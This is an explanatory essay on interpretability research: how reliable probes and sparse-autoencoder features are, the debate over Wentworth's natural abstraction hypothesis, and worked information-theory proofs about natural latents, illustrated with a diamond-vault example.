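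XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit it, and a richer task should rule more of them out. Méloux and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained networks to compute several logical functions at once. The number of explanations fell with each added function, up to four functions. But in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 different parts of the last few layers could each do those layers' work alone. The researchers accept that having many explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control a network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that have different basic quantities but make identical predictions. It does matter to an owner worried about the vault if the explanations disagree about a case that nobody has tried.

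The mappings in that study were simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that a mapping with no limit on its complexity can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. They assume, among other things, that the activations in each layer still determine which input the network received, and that any desired output can be produced by some setting of each layer's activations. Such a mapping can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and set the activations to values that produce the output the algorithm requires. The match gets a perfect score because the mapping contains the algorithm.

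Their experiments showed that ordinary training can find such mappings. In one task, a network received two pairs of items and had to say whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With a flexible mapping, a network with random weights scored over 80% on the swapping test, where guessing would score about half. In another task, Pythia language models read a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The two smallest models never learned to do this, yet the mapping still made them appear to use the algorithm. On models with random weights, the mapping scored 100%.

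It might help to test mappings on new names and to allow only linear mappings. When the test sentences contained names that were absent from the mapping's training data, its accuracy dropped sharply, so it had partly memorised the names. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear mappings, which can only rotate the activations, rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. A mapping with eight nonlinear layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model had learned anything.

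The case for allowing only linear mappings depends on how networks store concepts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable in a nonlinear form, although researchers have trained small recurrent networks that do. Sutter and colleagues read the evidence differently and think networks store some concepts nonlinearly. They still lean towards linear mappings for the sentence task, but say they can't give an argument for that intuition.

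### Features that look meaningful

Sparse autoencoder features can't be checked against an algorithm, so researchers often judge them by whether they make sense. To do this for thousands of features, they show a language model some text that activates a feature and ask for a description. A language model then uses the description to guess which other text activates the feature. The more accurate the guesses, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

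*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. Their interpretability scores were similar, especially for the largest models. Scores were near chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each word of the model's input with fresh random numbers.

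Random networks may score well because they still turn the same word into the same starting activations every time, and their later layers partly preserve the differences between words. In one random network, a feature responded to the word "papers" and its description correctly named that word, but training had nothing to do with the feature. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different words activated each feature. The range widened in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but stayed narrow in random ones. They do not rule out that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, but they conclude that a high average score does not show that they do.

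Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Each feature has a direction, a list of numbers that the autoencoder adds to the rebuilt activations when the feature is active. In one version, the directions started out random and could move only a limited distance during training. This version nearly matched a normal autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding single features that identify a topic or a sentiment (0.69 against 0.72). It also did as well at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for people in Paris (0.73 against 0.72).

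The features were less random than these figures suggest. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by about 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and a turn of that size can give a feature a similarity of 0.6 with any direction that training pushes it towards. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the autoencoder captured 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%. Accuracy on topics and sentiments hardly changed. The editing and rebuilding tests therefore measure something the autoencoder learned, while the topic test measures little beyond the effect of having tens of thousands of features to choose from.

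Another check is to train the autoencoder again from a different seed. If it finds the concepts that the network uses, it should find them both times. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the features from two runs and counted a pair as the same feature if their similarity was at least 0.7. On the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features had a counterpart. On a small Pythia model, 42% did, and even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. Some of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One, with an interpretability score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had no counterpart in the other run.

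In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the missing features by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The overlap is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because these autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule was looser. The unstable features mostly responded to punctuation and word fragments, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions.

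Taken together, however, the unstable features of one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those of any other run. How a run divides this region into features depends on the seed, so only the region itself is a finding about the network. A claim about one unstable feature should therefore become a claim about the whole region.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to reduce the instability by pooling the features from several runs, keeping those that recurred most often, and briefly training a new autoencoder from that starting point. The new autoencoder was more stable and rebuilt the activations about as well. An older design that penalises the total size of the features, instead of fixing how many can be active, had almost no unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variation, compared with 89% for the newer design. Longer training helped only up to a point,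 and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion words and word fragments.

### What to ask for, and what it costs

An interpretability score of 0.90 means little without the score the same method gets on a random network, so a reader judging a claimed mapping can ask for both. The random network needs no training, but the whole mapping method has to be run a second time. For Korznikov and colleagues, one autoencoder took about 12 hours on an A100, a processor commonly used for AI. The random weights should have the same average and spread as the trained ones, as in most of Heap and colleagues' randomized copies, so that a difference in scores reflects what the trained network learned and not the size of its activations.

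The quickest control for a probe is to fit it again to shuffled labels, which checks that it isn't just memorising and usually takes minutes. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a version of this in 2019, and others have since extended it to swapping tests, where it takes more compute because the network has to run again for every swap. The control can't detect that a mapping has learned the wrong concept. A probe for "an observer would think the diamond is present" will fail on shuffled labels just as a probe for "the diamond is present" would.

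Training with new seeds multiplies the computing time by the number of runs, so five autoencoders like those of Korznikov and colleagues would take about 60 hours on one processor. Few claims need close to 96 runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a modest number was enough to fill a pooled autoencoder mostly with stable features. Repeated runs also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the interpretability scores had failed to do, because very few features recurred across runs on a random GPT-2. But stability doesn't prove correctness either. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, probes trained from different seeds repeatedly detected that opinion.

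Limiting the mapping's complexity takes little computing time, at most a handful of extra runs to show how accuracy changes as the mapping grows from linear to many-layered. The researcher should fix the limit before seeing the results and test the mapping on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names. The main drawback is that a limited search can miss concepts. If a network stores "someone has tampered with the camera" in a nonlinear form, a search restricted to linear mappings will not find it, and the owner of the vault may conclude that no one has tampered with the camera.

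## What would refute the natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that a model will use the concepts the world makes useful to almost any mind. This gives researchers an idea of which concepts to look for in a model. Tests with shuffled labels and random networks don't, although they can expose a worthless mapping. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can check a mapping against the world instead of relying on human labels. Some critics doubt that any observation could refute it.

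### Several claims under one name

Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims: the world has good small summaries, people's concepts are those summaries, and a wide variety of other minds will learn them too. Any of these could be false on its own. People might have inherited poor summaries by historical accident, or the world might allow many equally good summaries, with different kinds of minds learning different ones.

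Wentworth treats the claims about the world and about people as empirical. He considers the claim about minds more mathematical because he hopes to prove theorems about which learners will acquire which concepts in which environments. He still expects to need experiments to work out the right theorems.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a summary and critique, breaks the claim about minds into four parts. The claim is that most minds learn their concepts from the same fairly small set, though no mind has to learn all of it; that the set is roughly discrete; that general-purpose minds can learn any concept in it; and that both humans and machine-learning models draw on it. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but would learn it from a few examples, so a missing concept of this kind does not count against the hypothesis.

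Part of the hypothesis is that natural concepts are discrete. A mind could track a gear's rotation speed, ω, and its temperature, T, or it could track only a mixture such as ω^α × T^β. Varying the exponents α and β smoothly would give a continuous range of slightly different concepts. The hypothesis predicts that minds will use ω and T and hardly ever the mixtures. Chan and colleagues expect some blurring, because slightly different concepts may suit minds with different values, but not so much that natural concepts form a continuum.

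They also distinguish a claim about how to describe the stock of natural concepts mathematically, which is that these concepts depend only on information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. For example, one can estimate a gear's speed from any patch of its atoms. Mathematicians can prove theorems about such information, but only observation can show whether minds use it.

According to Chan and colleagues, the theorems that existed in 2023 did not show that different minds converge, that natural concepts are discrete, or that the summaries are small. The theorems described all the recoverable information at once, and mixtures of ω and T are as recoverable as ω and T themselves. Several results also held only at infinite distance, so they would discard a gear's speed, which matters a few feet away but is lost in the noise in another galaxy. The definitions also depended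 on how a researcher divides a system into variables. Wentworth agreed with much of this criticism. The theory that he and Lorell have since developed handles finite cases better and gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's, but it does not predict which concepts a learner will use.

### Four conditions and a game

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood asks when a difference between two systems' concepts would refute the hypothesis, and finds that a defender could explain away every case. If a system with a colour camera has a concept of blue and one with a black-and-white camera doesn't, the defender can attribute the difference to the cameras. An islander with no contact with the modern world lacks the concept of a laptop, but the defender can say this is because the islander has never encountered one. A tarantula lacks the concept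 of Bulgaria, and learning material about the country wouldn't help, because its brain can't support the concept. Most people lack the honeybee's concept for the dance that signals nectar 40 metres away because they have no use for it.

Each excuse adds a condition to the hypothesis, until it applies only to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. A defender might answer that people can learn the bees' concept by reading about it. Harwood replies that the people who worked it out wanted to understand bees and still needed years of study, which does not fit well with the phrase "naturally converge".

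Bees and people differ in all of these respects at once, so Harwood designed a game in which only the constraints or the goals differ. The board is a 6-by-6 grid of black or white pixels. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, it gets a score. Under rule A, it earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Under rule B, it earns a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square.

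Under rule A, a player could follow 72 separate instructions, one for each pixel in each colour. If training penalises long programs, the player will probably learn four instructions instead, such as "if the cursor is in the top half and the pixel is white, flip it". These instructions require the concept "top half", so the length penalty determines whether the player forms that concept. Under rule B with the same penalty, the player needs the concepts "rim" and "inner square" instead of "top half".

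Each pair of concepts helps little under the other rule, as we can see by counting pixels. The scores below are the best possible, out of 36, for a player that has to give every pixel in a region the same colour.

| Regions the player can tell apart | Best score under rule A | Best score under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Top half, bottom half | 36 | 20 |
| Rim, inner square | 18 | 36 |
| Top rim, bottom rim, top inner, bottom inner | 36 | 36 |

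The 20 comes from painting the whole board white, which takes no concepts at all, and a random colouring scores 18 on average.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related effect in agents trained to seek objects of particular colours and shapes in a maze. Agents trained to seek black objects, which were the same colour as the maze walls, generalised by shape rather than colour. So agents in the same kind of maze relied on different features depending on their goals. However, an agent's choices show what it pursues, and it may still represent colours that it ignores.

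Harwood argues that with all four conditions attached, the hypothesis comes dangerously close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which systems converge if they are exactly the same in every respect. For any concept a defender names, he offers to change one of the conditions and describe a system that lacks the concept.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth answered Harwood in the comments and fully accepted only the condition about environments. He wrote that systems with different senses can still converge, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. For example, people can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to use both concepts as their science and technology improved. Another commenter cited Tadoma, a method by which deafblind people understand speech by touching the speaker's face.

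He rejected the conditions about constraints and goals. He wrote that a failure to converge across different constraints and goals is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided that these reward general-purpose abilities and the agents acquire those abilities.

Wentworth argues that an agent can reason correctly without a natural concept by working at a lower level, such as simulating every atom, but this may take exponentially more computation or an enormous amount of data. An agent can also reason efficiently with a concept that doesn't fit the world, but then its predictions will be wrong. He therefore expects agents that reason both efficiently and correctly to use natural concepts, whatever their goals. In the pixel game, a player without the concept "top half" needs 72 instructions instead of four, which is too small a difference to make any particular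 concept necessary.

Neither player in that game is general, so on Wentworth's account their disagreement doesn't refute the hypothesis. A general player would have to do well under many scoring rules. There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to colour the board, and if a rule were equally likely to require any of them, no region would be worth having a concept for. One pixel on Harwood's board carries no information about another, and the halves and the rim exist only in the scoring rules. A commenter on Harwood's post suggested putting both players on the same board. The players would want different colours for 18 of the 36 pixels, and each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

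Wentworth's other prediction also applies to weaker agents. They may use only part of the stock of concepts, and those with similar senses or goals will use more similar parts, but the concepts they use should not form a continuum.

### What "capable" has to mean

Under this reply, the hypothesis is testable only if "capable" is defined without reference to natural abstractions. Wentworth also wrote that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If "capable" were defined that way, an agent with alien concepts would never count as capable, and no agent could refute the hypothesis.

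An experimenter can avoid circular reasoning by choosing a set of tasks and a pass mark before looking inside any agent. The tasks have to vary enough that no single trick passes them all. Each agent also needs a fixed limit on computation and data, since the hypothesis doesn't apply to agents with enough of both to simulate everything. If two agents with different goals pass, and neither agent's concepts can be translated into the other's, the hypothesis has failed in that case.

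One failure to converge might not refute the hypothesis, because it is about "most" minds or "a wide variety" of them. Chan and colleagues report Wentworth's guess at the class he has in mind, "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", and say that its exact membership is unclear. The experimenter therefore has to state in advance which agents count and what share of them must converge. Harwood reports a suggestion from the researcher Alex Altair to replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement. In his version, small changes to an agent's goals should change its concepts only slightly, and a large change in its concepts should require exponentially different goals. Testing this would require defining distances between goals and between sets of concepts.

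The prediction of discreteness requires less of the agents. Suppose an experimenter trains a hundred small agents to run a machine, gives each a different goal, and allows each to store only one number about a certain gear. The prediction holds if nearly all of them store the gear's speed or its temperature, and fails if they store a smooth range of mixtures of the two. The memory limit is necessary because an agent that stored both quantities could compute every mixture, and a probe could find any of them. The experimenter could also get either result by choosing suitable goals, since an agent whose reward depends on the speed squared times the temperature would presumably store that product. A fair test would therefore need goals from an independent source, such as the jobs people give to real machines.

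A real case with a similar structure comes from 2023 experiments, mentioned by Chan and colleagues, on networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations. They met all four of Harwood's conditions, so even the heavily qualified hypothesis is not trivially true. But a finite group has only a limited number of basic representations, which are ways of writing its elements as matrices, and the networks learned different ones from that list. This is consistent with the hypothesis that minds learn subsets of a discrete set of abstractions. The list for groups comes from pure mathematics, though, and it is less obvious that concepts such as trees or consent belong to a similar one.

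All these tests assume that someone can tell which concepts an agent has. With a flexible enough mapping, researchers have found an algorithm in a network with random weights, but a more restricted mapping may miss concepts that are there. Either error would make a test of convergence unreliable. Testing the hypothesis is also circular, because it requires the same methods for reading concepts that the hypothesis was supposed to help check.

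Wentworth's proposed solution was an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would compute the natural concepts directly from a simulated environment, before anyone looks at an agent. Chan and colleagues explain that the obvious way to build one would require too much computation. To find what one part of a chair reveals about another, the tool would have to list every combination of states that the patches of wood in each part could take. With ten states per patch and a hundred patches, that is 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

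### What agreement would show

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues that Wentworth's claim would not be established even if agents turned out to share concepts. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both had to swim fast and save energy, but both shapes depend on having a spine. Squid, which have no spine, evolved a different shape. Learners might likewise share a concept because they faced similar pressures in similar environments, and lose it when their design or training changes. This weaker hypothesis keeps most of Harwood's conditions and predicts much of the same agreement as Wentworth's.

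An ordinary image classifier, for example, agrees with people about photographs of apples, but pixel changes that people barely notice can make it classify an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required consistent answers across them. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people. For instance, the changes that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. So the human-like concept of a mountain depended on a design choice. A defender can reply that classifiers are not general agents, but under Wentworth's hypothesis this kind of dependence should disappear as agents become more capable.

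One commenter on that post argued that the two hypotheses differ only if the shared pressures include some that not every physical mind faces. Every physical mind has to predict well and save time and memory. If those pressures are enough for convergence, the stronger hypothesis survives, but if minds also need similar designs or goals, it is much less interesting.

The AI systems most likely to pass a test of general ability today are large models trained on human writing and photographs, so their agreement with people is weak evidence for the hypothesis. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay critical of all such convergence claims, argues that more varied data would not remove this bias, because satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments that people designed, at resolutions and in categories that people chose. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against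 itself, is a better case because it saw no human games. Chan and colleagues count the human chess concepts that researchers found in it as evidence for the hypothesis. But the researchers relied on probes, and chess is a much narrower environment than the world.

The worry about human data is a bigger problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis than for ontology identification. Someone who wants to read the concepts of a model trained on human text may not care whether aliens would share them, but they do need to know whether the match with human concepts will last when further training moves the model away from that text.

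### The missing experiments

In 2023, Chan and colleagues complained that almost nobody had tested the hypothesis. They wrote that Wentworth had seemed optimistic in April, September and December 2021 about running experiments soon, but that there had been no major test nearly two years after he announced the project. They accepted that some experiments need theory first, but thought that researchers who studied trained networks directly were already learning more about convergence.

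Soon after announcing the project, Wentworth ran some small experiments on simulated networks of randomly wired variables with linear relations and Gaussian noise. In one, he compared two distant regions of 110 variables each and found that between three and ten numbers, depending on how one counts, captured the information one region gave about the other. This supports the claim about good summaries, at least for that kind of system, but not the claim about human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. The linear method did not lead to the general tool he wanted.

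In reply to the complaint, Wentworth said that in 2022 he had run simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments when they helped him reach the right answers quickly, not to convince others. This is a reasonable way to look for a theory, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging it.

Wentworth had also proposed an experiment that would test the claim about minds more directly. *The Pragmascope Idea* suggests training two networks with different architectures on the same data, then translating the concepts of one into those of the other. He later tried such a translation between simple image-generating networks. It worked better than an earlier attempt but revealed little about the networks' internals.

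The 2024 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth's regular account of his research, describes the largest effort since then. Starting in late 2023, he and Lorell spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into something practical by making specific edits to generated images, such as moving one person's head. Wentworth said the results were about as good as in his digit experiment, but there he had been satisfied with any natural-looking movement. The 2025 update describes seeking feedback from ordinary physical systems by checking how well the mathematics describes them, which tests the claim about the world but not the claim about minds.

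The natural abstraction hypothesis remains unrefuted mainly because no one has tried hard to refute it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten people work on the subject full-time, and the work it lists is mostly theory. Other researchers have measured how similarly different models represent the same inputs, but *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, from the Swiss university EPFL, reports that a team there has questioned what those scores mean. Nobody appears to have run the test described in Wentworth's reply to Harwood, which uses capable agents with different goals and constraints.

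### A list of candidates

If the hypothesis is true, a researcher interpreting the vault's predictor can start from a fairly short list of candidate concepts instead of every possible function of its activations. If those concepts are discrete, a few examples could single one out. With 1,000 candidates, ten yes-or-no examples could be enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, as long as each example rules out half of the remaining candidates. This might also explain how a child learns a word from a handful of examples.

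The diamond's presence and an observer's belief that it is present would both be useful concepts to many kinds of mind, so both are probably natural abstractions. The hypothesis rules out the countless mixtures of the two, but it doesn't determine which of the two concepts a given state in the predictor represents.

The natural abstraction hypothesis also leaves open which human words name natural concepts. As one of Harwood's commenters points out, people have measured length in metres, yards, cubits and stadia. This makes distance a good candidate for a natural concept, but not the metre. "Injury" and "consent" may be more like distance or more like the metre.

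The most important uncertainty is whether human values are a natural concept. Chan and colleagues note that if most AI systems learned them as one, even crude alignment methods might work. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* mentions that the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic language model, has led some people to think that training can find a general concept of good. The post leaves open whether that concept is natural or would diverge from the human one under strong optimisation, as the classifier's concept of an apple did. One commenter there doubts that "good" is natural in Wentworth's sense. Another traces it to humans' evolution as social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, and would not expect intelligent insects to share it. Even if "good" is not natural, an AI system that has to predict people would have a reason to learn what they call good,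 just as a player under rule A has to learn about the rim when it shares a board with a player under rule B. But having to predict people would not give the system a reason to want the same things.

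## What the natural latent theorems prove

Wentworth and Lorell's condition for translating a concept from one agent's model into another's is that the concept is a natural latent. Roughly, this means that the concept's value can be determined from either of two separate observations, and that once the value is known, neither observation gives any more information about the other. Suppose a person's concept meets this condition, and an AI system makes the same predictions about the two observations and has latent variables that fully explain the connection between them. The theorem then guarantees that some function computes the person's concept from those latent variables. The proof takes only a few lines, but it requires a way to measure how much information one variable gives about another.

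### Measuring information with coins

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is. If p(x) is the probability of the value x, the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is 0.918 bits for a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time, and 0 for a coin with two heads.

The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone learns Y. Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin flip but gets it wrong one time in ten. A listener still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the flip, the same as for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. When H(X|Y) is 0, X is a function of Y.

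The mutual information I(X;Y) is the uncertainty that learning Y removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the witness's report, the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), measures how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Suppose a magician picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, and flips it twice. The first flip reveals the second, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But someone who saw which coin the magician picked learns nothing about the second flip from the first, so the conditional mutual information is 0.

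The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

If a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and someone assumes it is fair, the divergence is 0.082 bits. The divergence is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that mutual information is a special case, the divergence between how two variables actually occur together and how they would occur together if they were independent. In the witness example, "heads, reported as heads" and "tails, reported as tails" each have a probability of 0.45, and the two kinds of mistake each have a probability of 0.05. If the report were independent of the coin, all four probabilities would be 0.25. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits, as before.

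### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two cameras photograph the pedestal in the vault at the same moment, producing photographs X₁ and X₂. The diamond is on the pedestal half the time. Each lens has a speck of dust, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, independently of the diamond and the other speck. Each photograph shows whether the diamond is there and where that camera's speck is.

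A latent variable Λ mediates between the photographs if they are independent given its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ)

Λ then accounts for everything the photographs have in common. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls in the same way, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far mediation fails by the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which the equation holds. For two observations, this error is the conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

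A latent variable is redundant if each observation alone determines its value, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame shows the bicycle's colour. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observation.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions. Here are the errors, in bits, for several latents that someone might use to describe the photographs.

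| Latent variable | Mediation error | Uncertainty after first photograph | Uncertainty after second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The first camera's speck | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the diamond is there | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The diamond and the first camera's speck | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The diamond and both specks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The diamond and an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 1 | 1 |

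Only the presence of the diamond has no errors. The unrelated coin flip in the last row fails the redundancy condition because neither photograph shows it, although a looser "stochastic" definition would allow it.

### Why a mediator fixes what the observations share

The core theorem relates two latents, Λ and Λ′, which may differ. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell compare Λ to the only pipe between X₁ and X₂, so any information present at both ends must have passed through it.

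To prove this, we fix any value λ of the mediator. Given λ, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given λ.

A variable can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. If q is the probability that Λ′ has a certain value given λ, independence means that the probability of Λ′ having that value and Λ′ having that value is q × q. These are the same event, so the probability is also q. Then q = q², so q must be 0 or 1. A fair coin flip, for example, is not independent of itself, because ½ is not ¼. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value given λ, which means that H(Λ′|Λ) = 0.

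Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem would be of little use without an approximate version. Wentworth and Lorell prove one using diagrams, and the post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves it using entropies. It also follows quickly from an inequality that Makarychev and Makarychev, in *Conditionally independent random variables*, call well known:

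H(Λ′) ≤ H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂) + I(X₁;X₂)

The uncertainty about Λ′, H(Λ′), is the sum of the uncertainty that remains once X₁ is known, H(Λ′|X₁), and the information X₁ gives about Λ′, I(Λ′;X₁). X₁ gives at least as much information about Λ′ and X₂ together as about Λ′ alone, so I(Λ′;X₁) is at most I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;Λ′|X₂). The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once X₂ is known. Substituting these bounds into the sum gives the inequality H(Λ′) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

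The inequality still holds for someone who knows Λ:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X₁,Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂,Λ) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

Extra knowledge never raises the average uncertainty, so the first two terms on the right are at most H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂). Neither of those is larger than the redundancy error of Λ′, and the third term is the mediation error of Λ. The uncertainty that the mediator leaves about the redundant variable is therefore at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

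H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

### Two thousand flips of a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell work out the bound for an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, both batches will have the same majority.

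The mediator Λ is the bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is 0. The redundant variable Λ′ is the majority in the first batch. The first batch therefore determines Λ′, while someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, according to a short computer calculation.

A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens for about 6% of the possible biases. The uncertainty in those cases is about 1 bit, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

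By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority. Since the majority has two possible values, their best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time. The bound is loose because it counts the redundancy error twice, although the first batch has none. Counting each batch's error separately gives 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The true figure is even lower, about 0.04 bits, because the exact bias predicts the majority better than an estimate from a second batch does.

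The number of flips matters a great deal. With only one flip in each batch, the second matches the first two-thirds of the time, so seeing one flip leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the other. Neither flip gives much information about the bias, and Wentworth and Lorell give this as a case with no good natural latent. A small error can also be misleading here. The two flips share just 0.082 bits of information, so a constant variable has a mediation error of only 0.082 bits and no redundancy error, even though it captures none of what the flips share. Carol's two batches share almost 4 bits, so an error of 0.058 bits is small by comparison.

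More precision can make a latent worse. The total number of heads in both batches can be observed, unlike the bias, but it is not a natural latent. Subtracting the first batch's heads from the total gives the second batch's heads exactly, so the batches are far from independent given the total. The total also fails the redundancy condition, because neither batch alone is enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about dice, and they think the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from unneeded precision.

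How one groups the observations also matters. The general bound grows with the number of observations, so it is poor for 1,000 separate die rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two batches of 500.

Temperature is a physical example. In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, you can estimate the temperature precisely from any region that contains enough molecules. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the state of one region from the detailed state of another some distance away.

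### Smallest, largest and unique

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the core theorem applies to it in both roles. Because it is redundant, every other mediator determines its value, which makes it the smallest mediator. In the vault, the latent "the diamond and the first camera's speck" also mediates, and anyone who knows it knows whether the diamond is there.

A natural latent is a mediator, so it determines the value of every other redundant variable and is therefore the largest redundant variable. For example, an observer can tell from either of two regions of gas whether the temperature is above 50°C, and anyone who knows the temperature also knows whether it is above 50°C.

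If two natural latents exist for the same observations, each determines the other. They can differ only in how their values are labeled, as when one uses "yes" and "no" and the other uses 1 and 0. In the approximate case, each leaves only a little uncertainty about the other, limited by the same bound. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes natural latents as a good choice for communication because two agents who look for one separately will arrive at the same variable.

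A redundant variable can contain at most the mutual information of the two observations, because each observation reveals all of the variable, and a mediator must contain at least that much, because everything the observations share goes through it. A natural latent is both, so it must contain exactly that much, which is 1 bit in the vault. For many pairs of observations, the largest redundant variable is smaller than the smallest mediator, so no exact natural latent exists. According to *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, there is then a tradeoff between the two errors, since a more detailed latent can mediate better but is harder to recover from one observation.

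Information theorists studied the largest redundant variable long before this work and called it Gács–Körner common information. It always exists, and *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (Chitambar, Fortescue and Hsieh, 2015) proves that it is unique up to relabelling. To find it, one draws a grid with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂, marks the combinations that can occur, and sorts the rows and columns into as many separate blocks as possible. In the vault example, the grid has 16 squares, 8 of which can occur. Four of these form a block in which both photographs show the diamond, and the other four form a block in which neither does. The largest redundant variable is the label of the block that contains the pair of photographs.

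An exact natural latent exists only if the block number also mediates. By a result in *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), the block number mediates exactly when it contains as many bits as the observations share.

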